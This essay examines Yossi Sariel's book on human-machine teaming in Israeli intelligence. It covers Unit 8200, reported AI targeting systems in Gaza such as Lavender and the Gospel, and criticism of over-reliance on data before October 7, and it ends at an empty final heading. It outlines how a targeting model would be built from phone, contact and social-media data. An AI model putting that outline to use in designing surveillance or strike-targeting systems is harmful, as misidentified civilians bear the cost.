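# Yossi Sariel's "The Human-Machine Team" and artificial intelligence in Israel's Unit 8200

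## Unit 8200, the author and the book's main argument

*The Human-Machine Team* (2021), by Brigadier General Y.S., is a book about artificial intelligence in national security. The initials stand for Yossi Sariel, an Israeli intelligence officer who took command of Unit 8200 about three months before the book came out. The unit is Israel's main producer of signals intelligence, which is gathered by intercepting calls, messages and other electronic signals. Sariel argues that analysts and learning machines should work as one team in which each improves the other's work, and he cares most about finding military targets faster. Journalists went back to the book in 2024 while reporting on the systems the Israeli military used to choose targets in Gaza.

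### The unit and its commander

Unit 8200, part of the Israel Defense Forces' Military Intelligence Directorate, intercepts communications, breaks codes and carries out cyber operations. It is usually compared to the US National Security Agency, though the Israeli military columnist Amir Oren likens it to that agency and US Cyber Command combined (*No Man in the Machine*, 2021). It is the largest unit in the Israeli military, with several thousand soldiers. Most are conscripts between 18 and 21 who leave after a few years, so the unit picks recruits who learn quickly.

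Oren writes that the directorate merges what the unit collects with reports from human sources, imagery and open sources, then sends the result to the General Staff's Operations Division, the air force, the navy, the regional commands and the front-line divisions. A commander's ideas about data therefore matter to people outside the unit. They also matter to the people under surveillance. In 2014, 43 veterans signed a letter protesting against the unit's collection of private information about Palestinians, and some 200 other reservists signed a letter in reply.

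Sariel was born in Haifa in 1978 and joined military intelligence in 1997. He served in Unit 8200, then as intelligence officer of a division on the Lebanese border, as head of the northern section of the directorate's research division, and as intelligence officer of Central Command, which covers the West Bank. He also headed the directorate's operational division. He wrote the book during a year of study at the National Defense University in Washington, where his adviser suggested "teaming" as a unifying theme. The text relies on American strategy papers from 2018 and early 2019, so much of the thinking is about two years older than the book. Sariel became commander of Unit 8200 on February 28, 2021, and the book appeared that May.

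Sariel's job was public despite the pen name. In October 2021 Amos Harel, a military analyst, reviewed the book in the newspaper *Haaretz* and called its author "Brig. Gen. Y., commander of Unit 8200". Harel found it hard to recall another senior officer on active service who had published a book on the working methods of his own field (quoted at length on the novelist Arnon Grunberg's blog, in *Synergy*). Sariel's name had also slipped out once, in 2021, when an Israeli association published a Housing Ministry official's diary with an entry for a meeting with the "Commander of 8200 - Yossi Sariel".

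The *Guardian* identified Sariel as the book's author on April 5, 2024. According to Israel National News, its reporters followed a digital trail from the book to a private online account in Sariel's name and confirmed his authorship with several sources. The military answered that the book was several years old and the officer had never personally used the address printed in it. It called the exposure of his details a glitch and promised an investigation, but did not dispute that he had written the book. Journalists at the magazine +972 also confirmed, for their investigation *Lavender the AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza*, that the author commanded the unit.

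### What the team is for

Sariel begins by arguing that machines draw information out of very large bodies of data better than people, who cannot read fast enough. But he says machines do not understand context, have no feelings or ethics, and cannot think "out of the box" as people can. He concludes that ranking one above the other is a mistake and that the two should learn together. He calls the result "super-cognition".

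The machine's part of the work is prediction, which Sariel, following the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, defines as using the data you have to generate information you lack. This covers guesses about the present as well as the future, such as where somebody has already hidden a rocket launcher. Sariel describes discovering this as a real "aha!" moment. It explains why he thinks machine learning suits intelligence work, which consists largely of filling in what an enemy conceals.

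Sariel thinks that machines now perform part of human cognition, which makes them more than another algorithm but much less than a mind. He disagrees with people who expect general AI, a machine able to replace a whole human being, and conclude that human history is nearly over. He also disagrees with those who say that AI is only mathematics and that nothing has changed. His example is the board game Go. AlphaGo beat the best players in the world, but people had to invent the game first. Similarly, he writes, a machine might one day lay out options for war or peace, but a person would still have to choose. He limits his argument to the next five to ten years because, he says, nobody can imagine the AI of 2040.

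The book opens with the October 27, 2018 attack on a Pittsburgh synagogue, in which a gunman who was on no watch list killed 11 people. Sariel asks the reader to imagine a warning light that flashes because an unfamiliar phone has entered the compound. A camera then recognises the man's face in the car park and alerts the police, because he has a licence to carry firearms and has written posts blaming Jews for helping migrants. His last post, announcing that he is going in, sets off a second alarm. Sariel writes that analysts could not have built that profile, however many there were, but that a machine could not have decided by itself to investigate the man.

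This is an odd illustration of teamwork, because the light, the camera and the alarms all work automatically and no analyst appears in the scene. Sariel also leaves out the false alarms. Many people with gun licences post hostile things online, and every first-time visitor to a synagogue brings an unfamiliar phone. Grunberg similarly found it worrying that a strange phone in a place of worship should set off an alarm at all, and he pointed out that an attacker could leave the phone at home.

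Sariel's account of the stabbings and car-rammings in Israel from October 2015 comes closer to a real team. The attackers often acted alone and on impulse, some without knowing a day earlier that they would do it, so there was no plot to intercept. The method he describes goes back and forth:

1. Analysts set the limits of the search and supply characteristics of past attackers.
2. Analysts and machine together work out a profile of a potential attacker.
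3. The machine searches the data and names specific suspects.
4. Analysts check the suspects and decide what to do.

Sariel credits this method with preventing "tens" of attacks every month. He does not say how many people the system flagged who had no intention of attacking. Prevented attacks are also hard to count because, by his own description, some attackers had not yet decided to act. The figure shows that he believed in the method, but it is weak evidence of how well it worked.

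### Havruta, and whether a machine can object

Sariel uses a story from the Talmud to explain the kind of learning he has in mind. It concerns *havruta*, an Aramaic word for companionship and the traditional practice of studying Jewish texts with a partner. In his telling, Rabbi Yohanan, the head of an academy, persuades a gang leader named Reish Lakish to become his study partner. When Reish Lakish dies years later, the cleverest student in the academy takes his place, and Yohanan soon says he wants to die. He explains that Reish Lakish answered every idea with 24 reasons why it was wrong, and the two then had to work out something better. The new partner offers 24 reasons why Yohanan is right, "so there is no new knowledge".

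On this account, a good partner objects, because one who only agrees is worse than useless. It is unclear whether a machine that proposes suspects or places can meet this demanding standard.

Sariel's first chapter suggests that people and AI cannot learn from each other. He writes that AI performs functions of human thought "but without the ability to think together as mutual learning", and that machine learning "acts as an assistant to the human". In the next chapter, he defines the human-machine team as a mutual process in which person and machine bounce ideas off each other. He does not reconcile the two statements. His chess example does not settle the matter either, because he says that Garry Kasparov, paired with the computer that beat him, would never again have lost to anyone, but cites no match in which such a pair played.

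A passage about analysts' questions best supports the metaphor. An analyst might ask the database who is usually asleep at 11 p.m. but in the past month has been awake between 1 and 4 a.m. In Sariel's scheme, both the question and the resulting list of names become features, or traits the machine can learn from. Intelligence organisations ask hundreds of thousands of such questions a month. The machine learns from the analysts' hunches and its answers prompt new questions, so in that sense the learning runs both ways.

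But none of it is objection. In the four steps above, people check the machine's conclusions, but it never checks theirs. A machine that learns from what analysts thought worth asking will tend to look where they already look, which makes it more like the agreeable student than Reish Lakish. A ranked list does sometimes contradict an analyst, in a sense, by naming a person nobody had considered or leaving out a favourite suspect, but it doesn't give the kind of reasons Yohanan missed hearing.

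A machine could start from an analyst's conclusion and search the data for evidence against it. Present-day language models can at least write out objections on request. Sariel's case studies, which cover targets, lone attackers, borders and computer viruses, include no machine that does this. The machines he describes work as very fast assistants under human supervision.

### FAST and the plan of action

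The second half of the book is about getting large organisations to adopt these ideas. Sariel calls his programme FAST, which stands for foundations, acceleration and singularity time.

The foundations are data and the equipment to use it. Sariel argues that security services should collect as much data of as many kinds as they can, and store and label it with cloud technology. They also need far more computing power and what he calls a "closed-open-closed" network, which is closed to outsiders, opens long enough to join secret data to material from the internet, and closes again once the two have merged. If an organisation can invest in only one thing, he writes, it should be the structure of its information. But he warns that putting data in order never ends and that a service could spend decades on it without producing anything, so he wants all the floors of the building to be built at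 the same time.

Acceleration means choosing a few existing strengths, such as cyber operations, border defence or the production of targets, and applying AI to those first. It also includes automating vehicles, weapons and analysts' tasks, and forming small units in which soldiers work alongside robots. Singularity time is a phrase from the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Sariel uses it more modestly, to call for special units and laboratories that work on ideas that look unrealistic today.

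Brigadier General Y.S then turns to a plan of action under five headings:

- data centres
- closer ties between government, universities and industry
- new structures inside the organisation
- faster acceleration
- the use of FAST in operations that combine several domains of war

Some of Sariel's advice is specific. Every organisation should have at least three or four AI experiments running at any time and should try to double the number of automated functions each year. Governments should build a "national data carrier", modelled on the national carriers that distribute water. He estimates that security services buy about 20 percent of their products and capabilities from outside, and says they should raise that to 80 percent for digital technology because private companies lead the field. The money should come out of existing budgets. Sariel compares this to paying a psychologist $200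 an hour, because the fee obliges the patient to take some responsibility for the treatment.

Much of this would also suit a bank or a hospital, and Sariel says that other fields can apply it. Little of it treats the machine as a study partner. FAST consists mostly of storage, networks, processors and automation, and automation often means that the machine takes over a person's work. Sariel expected that within five years machines would be able to do more than 80 percent of the tasks of the analysts who listen to and translate enemy conversations.

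### Reception before the war

Few people wrote about the book before October 2023, and those who did were mostly specialists. Harel's review was mostly friendly. He thought Sariel had explained a complex subject to lay readers without giving away the details of intelligence work. In his sharpest remark, about the Pittsburgh scene, he wrote that the proposed solution had already been in use for years, though not in Western democracies. Israel used similar methods in the occupied territories. Harel also overstated one forecast, reporting that 80 percent of the listeners would become unnecessary, when Sariel had written of 80 percent of their tasks.

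David Siman-Tov, a reserve lieutenant colonel at Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, took up the argument in April 2022 in The National Interest, an American foreign policy magazine. Sariel cites a 2018 article that Siman-Tov co-wrote. *How Artificial Intelligence Is Transforming Israeli Intelligence Collection* (Siman-Tov, 2022) repeats Sariel's division of labour between people and machines almost word for word and credits it to "the commander of Unit 8200", without naming the book. It also reports that machine translation from Arabic and Persian already let analysts read raw material without waiting for the collection units, and that the directorate had begun to give up some of its human translators and had set other staff to training the machines.

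Siman-Tov disagrees with Sariel about where to begin using machines. He writes that they could not yet ask questions or summarise findings well enough, and that making a machine responsible for attacks could have devastating consequences. He would start with intelligence work that puts no lives at risk and build trust gradually. Sariel's first and longest case study, by contrast, is a "targets machine", a system that learns from many kinds of data to propose new places to strike.

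Oren's November 2021 column bears directly on the question of the objecting partner, though it does not mention the book. Oren argues that AI can help with how, when and where to fight but may fail on whether to fight. In 1973, Israel's leaders knew that President Anwar Sadat of Egypt was threatening war but reasoned that he would not start one yet. Oren thinks no algorithm would have been compelling enough to overrule them. Sariel would agree that the decision belongs to people. However, Oren also suggests an arrangement that Sariel does not consider, in which the machine's assessment becomes the default and leaders have to produce convincing arguments against it. This reverses the roles in *havruta*, with the machine's assessment as the position and people supplying the 24 objections. Oren offers it only as a possibility, and he ends by insisting that judgements about war are too important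 to leave to machines.

### After the army

Sariel announced his resignation in September 2024 over the failures that preceded the October 7 attack, as Israel Hayom reported in *Unit 8200 commander announces resignation* (2024). In February 2026 he joined the board of Decart AI, an Israeli artificial intelligence company. He has also founded Alma Labs, a start-up that aims to bring AI education into schools and is counting on government contracts.

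## The "targets machine" and the targeting systems reported in Gaza

In his longest case study, written with Lebanon in mind, Sariel proposes the targets machine as a way to find and hit hidden rocket launchers while limiting harm to civilians. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that Iran supports, had more than 100,000 rockets by his count and kept its launchers among houses in towns and villages. It fired more than 4,000 rockets into Israel during the 33 days of the 2006 war. Sariel expected thousands a day in the next war, including guided missiles. Israel would have to find tens of thousands of launchers, and he admits that hitting them without harming large numbers of civilians would be very difficult.

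### The human bottleneck

Brigadier General Y.S asks the reader to imagine 80,000 targets ready before a war and another 1,500 each day of fighting. He calls them "targets in context" because the military should also know when to strike, including whether fighters are at each launcher at that moment and whether an attack would harm civilians.

Sariel bases the numbers on his idea of how wars end. He argues that an enemy whose situation gets worse every day will want to stop quickly, so the military has to keep hitting more targets. He doesn't name a war that ended because one side kept finding more targets. In past wars, analysts prepared most targets in advance, and many had changed by the time the fighting began.

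Sariel thinks there is a human bottleneck in both locating targets and approving them. Preparing 80,000 targets would take thousands of investigators years, and within weeks or months nobody could be sure which targets still mattered. During a war, he writes, no number of investigators could produce enough targets.

Delays in searching for targets differ from delays in approving them, though Sariel treats both as one problem. Suppose that "thousands" of investigators means 2,000 and that "years" means two years of 2,000 working hours each. Each target then takes 100 hours of work. Much of that time presumably goes to reading and searching, which a machine could take over without making anyone less careful. During approval, a person decides whether the search got it right. If people approve targets faster only because they look at less, the military loses that check.

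### How to build the machine

Sariel says that Facebook does basically the same thing when it suggests friends. He goes through the work in order:

1. Gather data on the battlefield and the population, including images, mobile phone data, phone contacts and social media connections. More data is better, and so is more variety.
2. Organise the data so that a machine can read it and link one kind to another. Sariel considers this harder than the science and blames it for many failed projects.
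3. Choose a model, meaning the set of traits that the machine will look for and the importance it gives to each.
4. Train the model by running it against the data again and again and correcting it, for example if it relies too heavily on patterns in pictures.
5. Evaluate it on data that it has never seen.
6. Tune it, giving more weight to any trait that did especially well.
7. Predict. The machine takes in secret and public data and suggests places where launchers may be.

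The model can use a few strong features, which tie secret information to specific locations. It can also use hundreds or thousands of weak ones. Sariel's examples of weak features are being in a WhatsApp group with a Hezbollah member, getting a new phone every few months and changing address frequently. He thinks the best model would combine both.

Sariel's three weak features all describe people, although the machine is supposed to find launchers. It would presumably identify suspicious people and then check the places they use, but he doesn't explain this step. Each feature also fits many harmless people. Someone might be in a WhatsApp group with a Hezbollah member because they live in the same building. Thousands of weak signs can add up to good evidence if they are reasonably independent, but one harmless event can produce several of them, as when a family flees its home and changes address,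 phone and contacts at once.

That is a particular problem in a war, when many families flee. Sariel recognizes the general difficulty, writing that everything changes during a war, that enemies try to confuse the machine, and that a model based on the last war can't simply be reused in the next. He argues that only the war is a singular event, not the data, so the military should build its models from the data, but this doesn't help much if the war changes the data too.

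Sariel's description of testing also has gaps. He wants to build the model with a control group of targets that the military knows are real, but he doesn't mention a second group of places that it knows are harmless. Without one, a model that flagged every building in Lebanon would get a perfect score. He also goes straight from tuning to prediction. Engineers who adjust a model after seeing its test results have partly fitted it to the test, so they need new data to measure how good it is.

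### What an 80 percent match could mean

Sariel writes that in evaluation "usually a 70% or 80% match is good enough". He never defines "match", and how to interpret these percentages depends heavily on the definition.

One possibility is that the model correctly classifies 80 percent of the places it examines. To illustrate with numbers that aren't from the book, suppose there are 1,000,000 places where a launcher could be, and 10,000 of them have one. The model is right 80 percent of the time, both for places with a launcher and for places without one.

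| | Launcher | No launcher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places examined | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by the model | 8,000 | 198,000 | 206,000 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 792,000 | 794,000 |

Only 8,000 of the 206,000 flags are correct, or about 4 percent. The model makes mistakes at the same rate for places with and without a launcher, but there are 99 times as many places without one, so they produce most of the flags.

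The machine could rank the places on this list by score and select only the top few thousand, and a much larger share of those might be right. But analysts have to include places with lower scores to reach the goal of 80,000 targets.

"Match" could also mean that 80 percent of the targets on the final list are correct. That machine would be far better, but it would still put 16,000 wrong places on a list of 80,000 and add 300 more on each day that it produced 1,500 targets. At 70 percent, the figures would be 24,000 and 450. Or Sariel may mean that the model finds 80 percent of the launchers in his control group, in which case the number doesn't measure false alarms.

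A standard of 70 or 80 percent is reasonable for suggesting friends on Facebook, where the user ignores a bad suggestion. It could also be reasonable for telling analysts where to look first, depending on what they do next.

### How long approval takes

One officer who spends 20 seconds on each target could approve a day's 1,500 targets in a little over eight hours. At 30 minutes each, the same targets would take 750 hours, or a day's work for about 94 people.

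Ninety-four qualified people is a lot, but a military whose signals intelligence unit alone has several thousand soldiers could probably find them. On these numbers, the approval bottleneck looks more like a staffing problem than a limit of human thought. But if only 4 percent of the machine's flags are right, reviewers need to check about 38,600 of them to find 1,500 real targets, and at 30 minutes each that would take some 2,400 people every day. A modest staff is therefore enough only if the model is strong. With a weak model, the military needs a very large staff or it will approve mostly mistakes.

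Sariel keeps people in the process. He writes that the team of analysts and machines "helps monitor ethical issues", and that its decisions are therefore "mutual decisions" and not "machine decisions". But he doesn't say how the team monitors these issues, how long an approver should spend on a decision, or what the approver should look at, so we can't tell whether that person would have enough time and information to say no.

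He also expected machines to take over more than half of cross-checking within a few years. Cross-checking means looking for different pieces of information that support each other, and he describes it as a test of a good analyst. If the machine both proposes a target and cross-checks it, the person approving the target has less independent evidence to judge it by.

Later in the book, Sariel asks whether armies are going to take human lives based on AI, and whether they would attack a place with people in it "just because machine-learning decided" that the time and place were right. He moves on without answering to his chapter on FAST, his programme for adopting AI, and doesn't raise the question again. In the plan of action, he recommends setting up new units to produce targets from big data.

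### The lone attackers

Sariel's second case study is about people from the start. In October 2015, he writes, Israel was going "from terror attack to terror attack and from funeral to funeral". After each stabbing or car-ramming, intelligence officers looked back and felt they must have missed some sign. They responded with the four-step method, in which the machine picks out suspects and analysts check them.

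Looking back at past attacks is a risky way to find warning signs. An attacker may have slept away from home the night before, but so did many people who didn't attack anyone. The sign's usefulness depends on how much more common it is among attackers, and Sariel gives no figures for this.

Sariel gives no source or count for the "tens" of attacks prevented each month. He says the task would otherwise need more than 20,000 analysts and more than 20,000,000 years. He uses the same two numbers for breaking the Enigma code and spotting the Pittsburgh gunman, so they are clearly a figure of speech. Testing the claim would require knowing what the security services did with the suspects and how the number of attacks changed compared with places or periods without the method.

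Attackers are also much rarer than the launchers in the earlier example. Suppose a population of 1,000,000 includes 100 future attackers, and a model is again right about 80 percent of the attackers and 80 percent of everyone else. It would flag 80 attackers and about 200,000 other people, and analysts would have to do nearly all the work of telling the two groups apart. Sariel's team may well have had a much better model, or used it only on a small group, but he doesn't say. He also doesn't say whether "deciding how to act" meant a warning, a visit or an arrest. If it meant an arrest, the security services could at least release someone they had arrested by mistake.

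Sariel writes that analysts targeting an enemy army start with a place and then ask who is there, while analysts trying to stop a terrorist attack often start with a person and then try to locate him. The systems that journalists described in Gaza include one that starts with places and one that starts with people.

### The Gospel and Lavender

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, can propose dozens of buildings and other structures to strike each day, according to Common Dreams. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* reports that the system produces targets "almost automatically" and quotes a former intelligence officer who calls the result "a mass assassination factory". Both phrases come from an earlier investigation by +972 Magazine and its sister publication, Local Call. Dozens a day is well short of Sariel's 1,500, but his figure was for a war against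 an enemy with a larger arsenal, in a larger territory.

Lavender reportedly rates people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Yuval Abraham, a journalist in Jerusalem, described it in April 2024 after speaking to six Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war and worked directly with AI targeting. According to +972 Magazine's *Lavender*, the system was formally meant to mark all suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones. It marked as many as 37,000 people, along with their homes, and the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war.

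The officers said that the army gave them sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, and didn't require them to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) recounts that this officer normally spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male.

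Global Player gives the reported error rate as about 10 percent. If that held for all 37,000 people, Lavender marked about 3,700 of them by mistake. This would be better than the book's standard if Sariel's "match" means the share of targets that are correct. But even a low error rate can mean many deaths when the list is long and one mistake can kill a family. The rate also depends on who counts as a correct target, since the system was meant to include the most junior members.

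Checking that a target is male would do very little about these errors, because it would pass every man the system had wrongly marked. It would catch only the women the system had marked, perhaps because they were using a relative's phone. Spending twenty seconds on each of 37,000 people would take about 206 hours. Spending half an hour on each would take 18,500 hours, which 100 reviewers could finish in a little over three weeks of eight-hour days. Even in a war, that doesn't seem impossible to do before deciding whether to bomb people's homes.

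Another system, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked people whom Lavender had marked and alerted the military when they went home. Abraham told Democracy Now! that the targeting systems, combined with an "extremely permissive" bombing policy, led to "entire Palestinian families being wiped out inside their houses". His sources also said that in the early weeks the army allowed an unprecedented number of civilian deaths for each target that Lavender marked. The policy matters as much as the software, because people decided how many bystanders the army could kill with each target.

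Fortune (2024) also noted that, during years of warnings about AI in war, much of the coverage had concentrated on autonomous weapons like those in *The Terminator*. Sariel rejects that picture too, and nothing the officers described requires such weapons. People still gave the final approval, though by the officers' account many of them did little else.

### What Israel denies

Israel disputes several parts of the investigation. In a statement in April 2024, the military described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence about members of armed groups, and said it was not a list of people approved for attack. The military also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

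This contradicts the officers on the main point, whether anyone had to check the basis for the machine's output. Both accounts could be partly true if the written rules required an independent check and commanders stopped insisting on it in the first weeks. Records of how long officers spent on each target and which files they opened would do much to settle the question.

The figures for Lavender all come from one investigation and its anonymous sources. +972 and Local Call shared the material with the *Guardian*, which published its own report, and many other outlets then repeated the numbers. Repeating them added no evidence. But the testimony of six officers with direct experience is serious evidence about how the army used the system. The 20-second figure is weaker because it comes from one officer describing a personal habit, which may not be typical.

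### Was the book a blueprint?

The investigation itself connects the system to Sariel. *Israel Is Using AI to Direct Its Bombing Terror Campaign*, Progressive Hub's reprint, quotes his passage on the human bottleneck and continues, "Such a machine, it turns out, actually exists."

The machine proposed in the book resembles the system the officers described. The book's machine would combine many small facts about people's phones, contacts and movements to produce targets at great speed, and the book describes human approval as slowing the work down. The officers described a system that marked tens of thousands of people and a review that took seconds. Sariel had also commanded Unit 8200 for more than two years when the war began, so he was in a position to promote his ideas.

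But the book's example is rocket launchers, whereas Lavender rates people. The Gospel is closer to the targets machine in this respect. Lavender looks more like the lone-attacker method, which also produces a list of suspects, although being on Lavender's list could lead to an air strike. If Sariel's account of that method is accurate, Israeli intelligence was using machines to pick out individuals years before he published anything, so the book may partly describe work already under way.

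The seven steps are also weak evidence, because they are the normal way to build a machine-learning system, and Sariel cites a standard textbook for them. Two teams working independently would both gather data, train a model and test it. The choice of features is stronger evidence, but any intelligence service looking for members of a secret organisation would probably think of phones and contacts.

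The reported use of timing fits the book less well. Sariel wanted the military to know who was at a target so that it could strike when it would harm the fewest civilians. "Where's Daddy?" reportedly used the same kind of knowledge to find men at home, often with their families. An engineer could have taken the method from the book and ignored its stated purpose, or developed the same method without reading the book. The similarity between the book and a secret system isn't enough to show which happened, but planning documents or testimony from Lavender's designers could be.

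## The criticism that the unit relied too much on data before October 7

On October 7, 2023, fighters led by Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, crossed into southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Sariel had commanded Unit 8200 for two years and seven months by then. His critics, some of them former officers of the unit, say it had come to trust data and software too much and had neglected the people who understood Hamas. Sariel and his defenders respond that the unit had obtained the attack plan, and they attribute the failure to what people believed about it.

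### The answer is already in the data

Sariel introduces his doctrine with the joke that the best place to hide a corpse is on page two of a Google search. Intelligence officers used to read thousands of items hoping to find one piece of a puzzle. Google users ask a question and expect the answer near the top of the first page. If it isn't there, they assume they searched badly and try other words.

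Brigadier General Y.S argues that when data is nearly unlimited, it contains a possible answer to almost every question, and an analyst who finds nothing should conclude that "we have not asked the right question". He also thinks intelligence services spend too much effort on gaining new access, such as to a closed office or a secret network. In his view, the winners will be those who make the best use of the information that already exists, especially on the internet.

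This advice is good for someone who gives up after one search, but it has no stopping point. An analyst can always blame the question and so never learn that the data lacks the answer. Some secrets never reach a database. Hamas, for example, reportedly planned the attack partly over wired phones to avoid Israeli interception. Sariel mentions an older way of coping with such gaps, which was to use deep knowledge of the enemy to work out his logic, but he assigns it to the "traditional approach" and doesn't say what role it should have now.

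He applies the same thinking to borders. A "smart border" would have sensors and drones along its length, and machine learning would connect their readings and flag any changes. The threats he lists include the attack tunnels that Hamas dug along the Gaza border.

Sariel's warnings about singular wars and enemies who confuse the machine apply here too, and he says that analysts have become more important. However, he gives those warnings in a passage about obstacles to adopting AI, and his concern there is that security services will hesitate. He says much less about the risk that they will adopt AI and then trust it too much.

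### What the critics say

When Sariel resigned, the *Guardian* reported that he had been accused of fostering "technological hubris" and neglecting more old-fashioned methods. Palestina Komitee reposted the article as *Head of Israeli spy agency Unit 8200 resigns over 7 October failings*. In a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, three sources said that Sariel and other intelligence leaders had cut Arabic language specialists, removed several leaders they considered resistant to AI, and disbanded some groups that didn't work on data mining. One source said that by October 7 about 60 percent of the unit's staff worked in engineering and technology, twice the share of a decade earlier.

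Two former senior commanders told the *Post* that the focus on AI was a significant reason for the surprise on October 7. They said it had worn away a "culture of warning" in which even junior analysts could bypass their bosses and brief top commanders. Former commanders had also met to share their worries about a "religious attitude toward AI" in the unit.

The sources described weaknesses in the software. Hamas members often used *batikh*, the Arabic word for watermelon, as code for a bomb, and one system could not distinguish those conversations from ones about the fruit. An internal audit found that some tools missed important Arabic slang. Senior commanders received reports that didn't show whether a finding came from an analyst or an algorithm, so they couldn't judge how far to trust it.

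Most of these people spoke anonymously and after the attack, when people in Israeli intelligence had reason to blame one another. Some may also have lost influence in the reorganisation they criticised. But Siman-Tov had written in 2022, before the attack, that the directorate was giving up some of its human translators, which makes the account of the cuts more believable.

The 60 percent figure is weaker evidence about Sariel personally. If the share of technical staff rose evenly over the decade, about 22 points of the 30-point increase came before he took command. The *Post*'s sources say he sped up the change, which may be true, but he didn't start it. The unit had been experimenting with data science for more than seven years when he arrived.

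The critics also disagree with each other. Former senior officials of the unit who spoke to The Jerusalem Post in 2024 complained that the number of engineers and academics in military intelligence had fallen dramatically. They wanted more of them because they thought the glamour of hacking had attracted people who wanted quick wins and had too little training in patient work. The *Post*'s source may have counted everyone in a technical job, while these officials may have meant people with an engineering education. Either way, both groups complained about shallow work but had nearly opposite ideas about whom the unit should have hired.

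### The radios and the fence

The clearest charge that the unit gave up a source is that it stopped monitoring Hamas fighters' radios in real time. Yoav Limor, a military commentator, wrote in Israel Hayom's *Unit 8200 could have saved Israel from Oct. 7* (2023) that this happened in the months before the attack. Other press accounts put the decision about a year before the attack. Limor says officers at all levels approved it for professional reasons, but that the real cause was pride, "the belief that we will know everything, always". He thinks live monitoring would at least have given the army time to move forces and reduce the scale of the invasion.

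That seems plausible for the last hours, when thousands of men had to gather and move. It is less clear that the radios would have revealed anything earlier if the planners didn't use them.

It would also be wrong to blame this decision directly on the book. Sariel wanted more data and a minute-by-minute picture of the enemy in wartime, and switching off a live source goes against both aims. His low opinion of the search for new access may have made old-fashioned listening look expendable, but Limor says many people approved the decision, and he doesn't connect it to data mining.

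The Gaza fence was the closest thing Israel had to a smart border. It cost billions of shekels and had advanced underground sensors to detect tunnels. The former officials who spoke to The Jerusalem Post said that Southern Command, which is responsible for Gaza, was so impressed by the fence that it believed nobody could breach it. According to Lawfare, Hamas broke through with explosives and bulldozers and disabled the surveillance equipment with cheap drones.

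Sariel considers an enemy who confuses the sensors, but not one who blows them up. In a good network, the loss of dozens of cameras at once should be enough to set off an alarm. But the attackers would already have been at the fence by then, and Israel had few troops nearby and no second line of defence. Southern Command was responsible for the fence, so this failure is a reason to trust sensors less in general but is only weak evidence about Unit 8200.

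### The plan and the officer who warned

Israeli intelligence first uncovered a Hamas plan to overrun the border communities and bases in 2018, and in May 2022 it obtained a much more detailed version. The military called it "Jericho Wall". Israel Hayom (2024) credits Unit 8200 with obtaining the 2022 document, which it calls "a genuine gold mine".

Most of the senior officers who discussed the plan thought it described the force Hamas hoped to build one day. According to Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*, only two or three fairly junior non-commissioned officers insisted that Hamas could carry it out. One of them was "V.", a career soldier in Unit 8200 who specialised in Hamas.

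V. compared the intelligence collected over a long period with what Hamas was doing on the ground. On July 6, 2023, she sent an email headed "Death in the kibbutz, at any cost". According to Yoni Kempinski's Hebrew report *She Warned Before October 7* (2026), the email described a long exercise that two companies of Hamas's elite force had held in front of senior commanders at the end of May. They used jeeps and motorcycles and practised shooting down aircraft. They stormed a mock kibbutz and raised their flags over its synagogue and its office. In another part, they attacked a mock army base, with orders to kill the soldiers there.

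Her superiors had reportedly dismissed her analysis as imaginary, but in late September or early October she wrote again, to the intelligence officer of the Gaza Division and other senior officers. IDA, an American defence research institute, quotes her as telling them that the plan was "no longer a plan only on paper". She compared her email to blowing the shofar, the ram's horn that a biblical watchman sounds to warn his people of an approaching enemy.

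This story supports both sides. Sariel's premise was partly right, because the data showed what a Hamas attack would look like more than a year before it happened. But V. understood what the data meant because she knew Hamas well and compared a document with an exercise, which is the kind of work critics say the unit had stopped valuing. The *Post*'s sources said she couldn't get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time, which supports the critics' complaint about the culture of warning. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because her emails reached officers responsible for Gaza, and they didn't believe her.

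V. was also the kind of objecting partner whom Rabbi Yohanan missed. Israeli military intelligence had made that role formal after the surprise of 1973, when it set up a devil's advocate team to argue against accepted views. Former officials told The Jerusalem Post that people in such jobs tend to do the work mechanically and avoid being too critical. In the weeks before the attack, the army also set up "red teams" to re-examine its assumptions about Hamas. At the end of September, they largely agreed with the prevailing view that Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader in Gaza, did not want a war.

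### Sariel's reply

Sariel's first defence was that his unit had done its job. According to Limor, he said in internal discussions after the attack that all the information had been available and that the research division's analysts hadn't known what to do with it. Limor rejects this, writing that the unit had the evidence "right under its nose" and neither acted on it nor passed it on.

Limor's charge is too strong if it covers the attack plan and V.'s last warning, because officers outside the unit had discussed the plan and V. sent her warning to the Gaza Division. The charge may be true of other material. Limor also accuses heads of listening units of not answering their phones when they were needed for a consultation in the hours before the attack, as worrying intelligence accumulated.

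Yitzhak Ben-Israel, a retired major general and a founder of Israel's cyber programme, defended the unit in The Jerusalem Post. He said that Unit 8200 is a collection agency, and that it collected the key facts about the plan and gave them to the people responsible for assessing them. He thought that collectors who took on analysis might do it badly. Other former officials replied that separating collection from analysis cuts analysts off from the original material, so they read reports without knowing how good the source was.

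Ben-Israel's defence that Unit 8200 only gathered material fits the unit's formal role better than it fits the aims Sariel set out in his book. Sariel criticised collection units for keeping raw information from researchers. He wanted to end the monopoly on data and have analysts and machines make predictions together.

In his resignation letter of September 2024, quoted by Israel Hayom, Sariel wrote that "the detailed information we collected and distributed" failed to shatter basic assumptions within the unit or among its partners. He thus admitted a failure of judgement inside Unit 8200 as well as outside it. He also admitted that the unit had failed to obtain the "intelligence gold" that would have revealed the hour of the attack. In a passage quoted by TRT World, he spread the blame more widely, writing that "we all failed as a political and operational system".

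Sariel's doctrine did badly at predicting when Hamas would attack. An analyst who followed it would have kept rephrasing the question, but the unit needed a source close to the few people who knew.

### What the inquiries found

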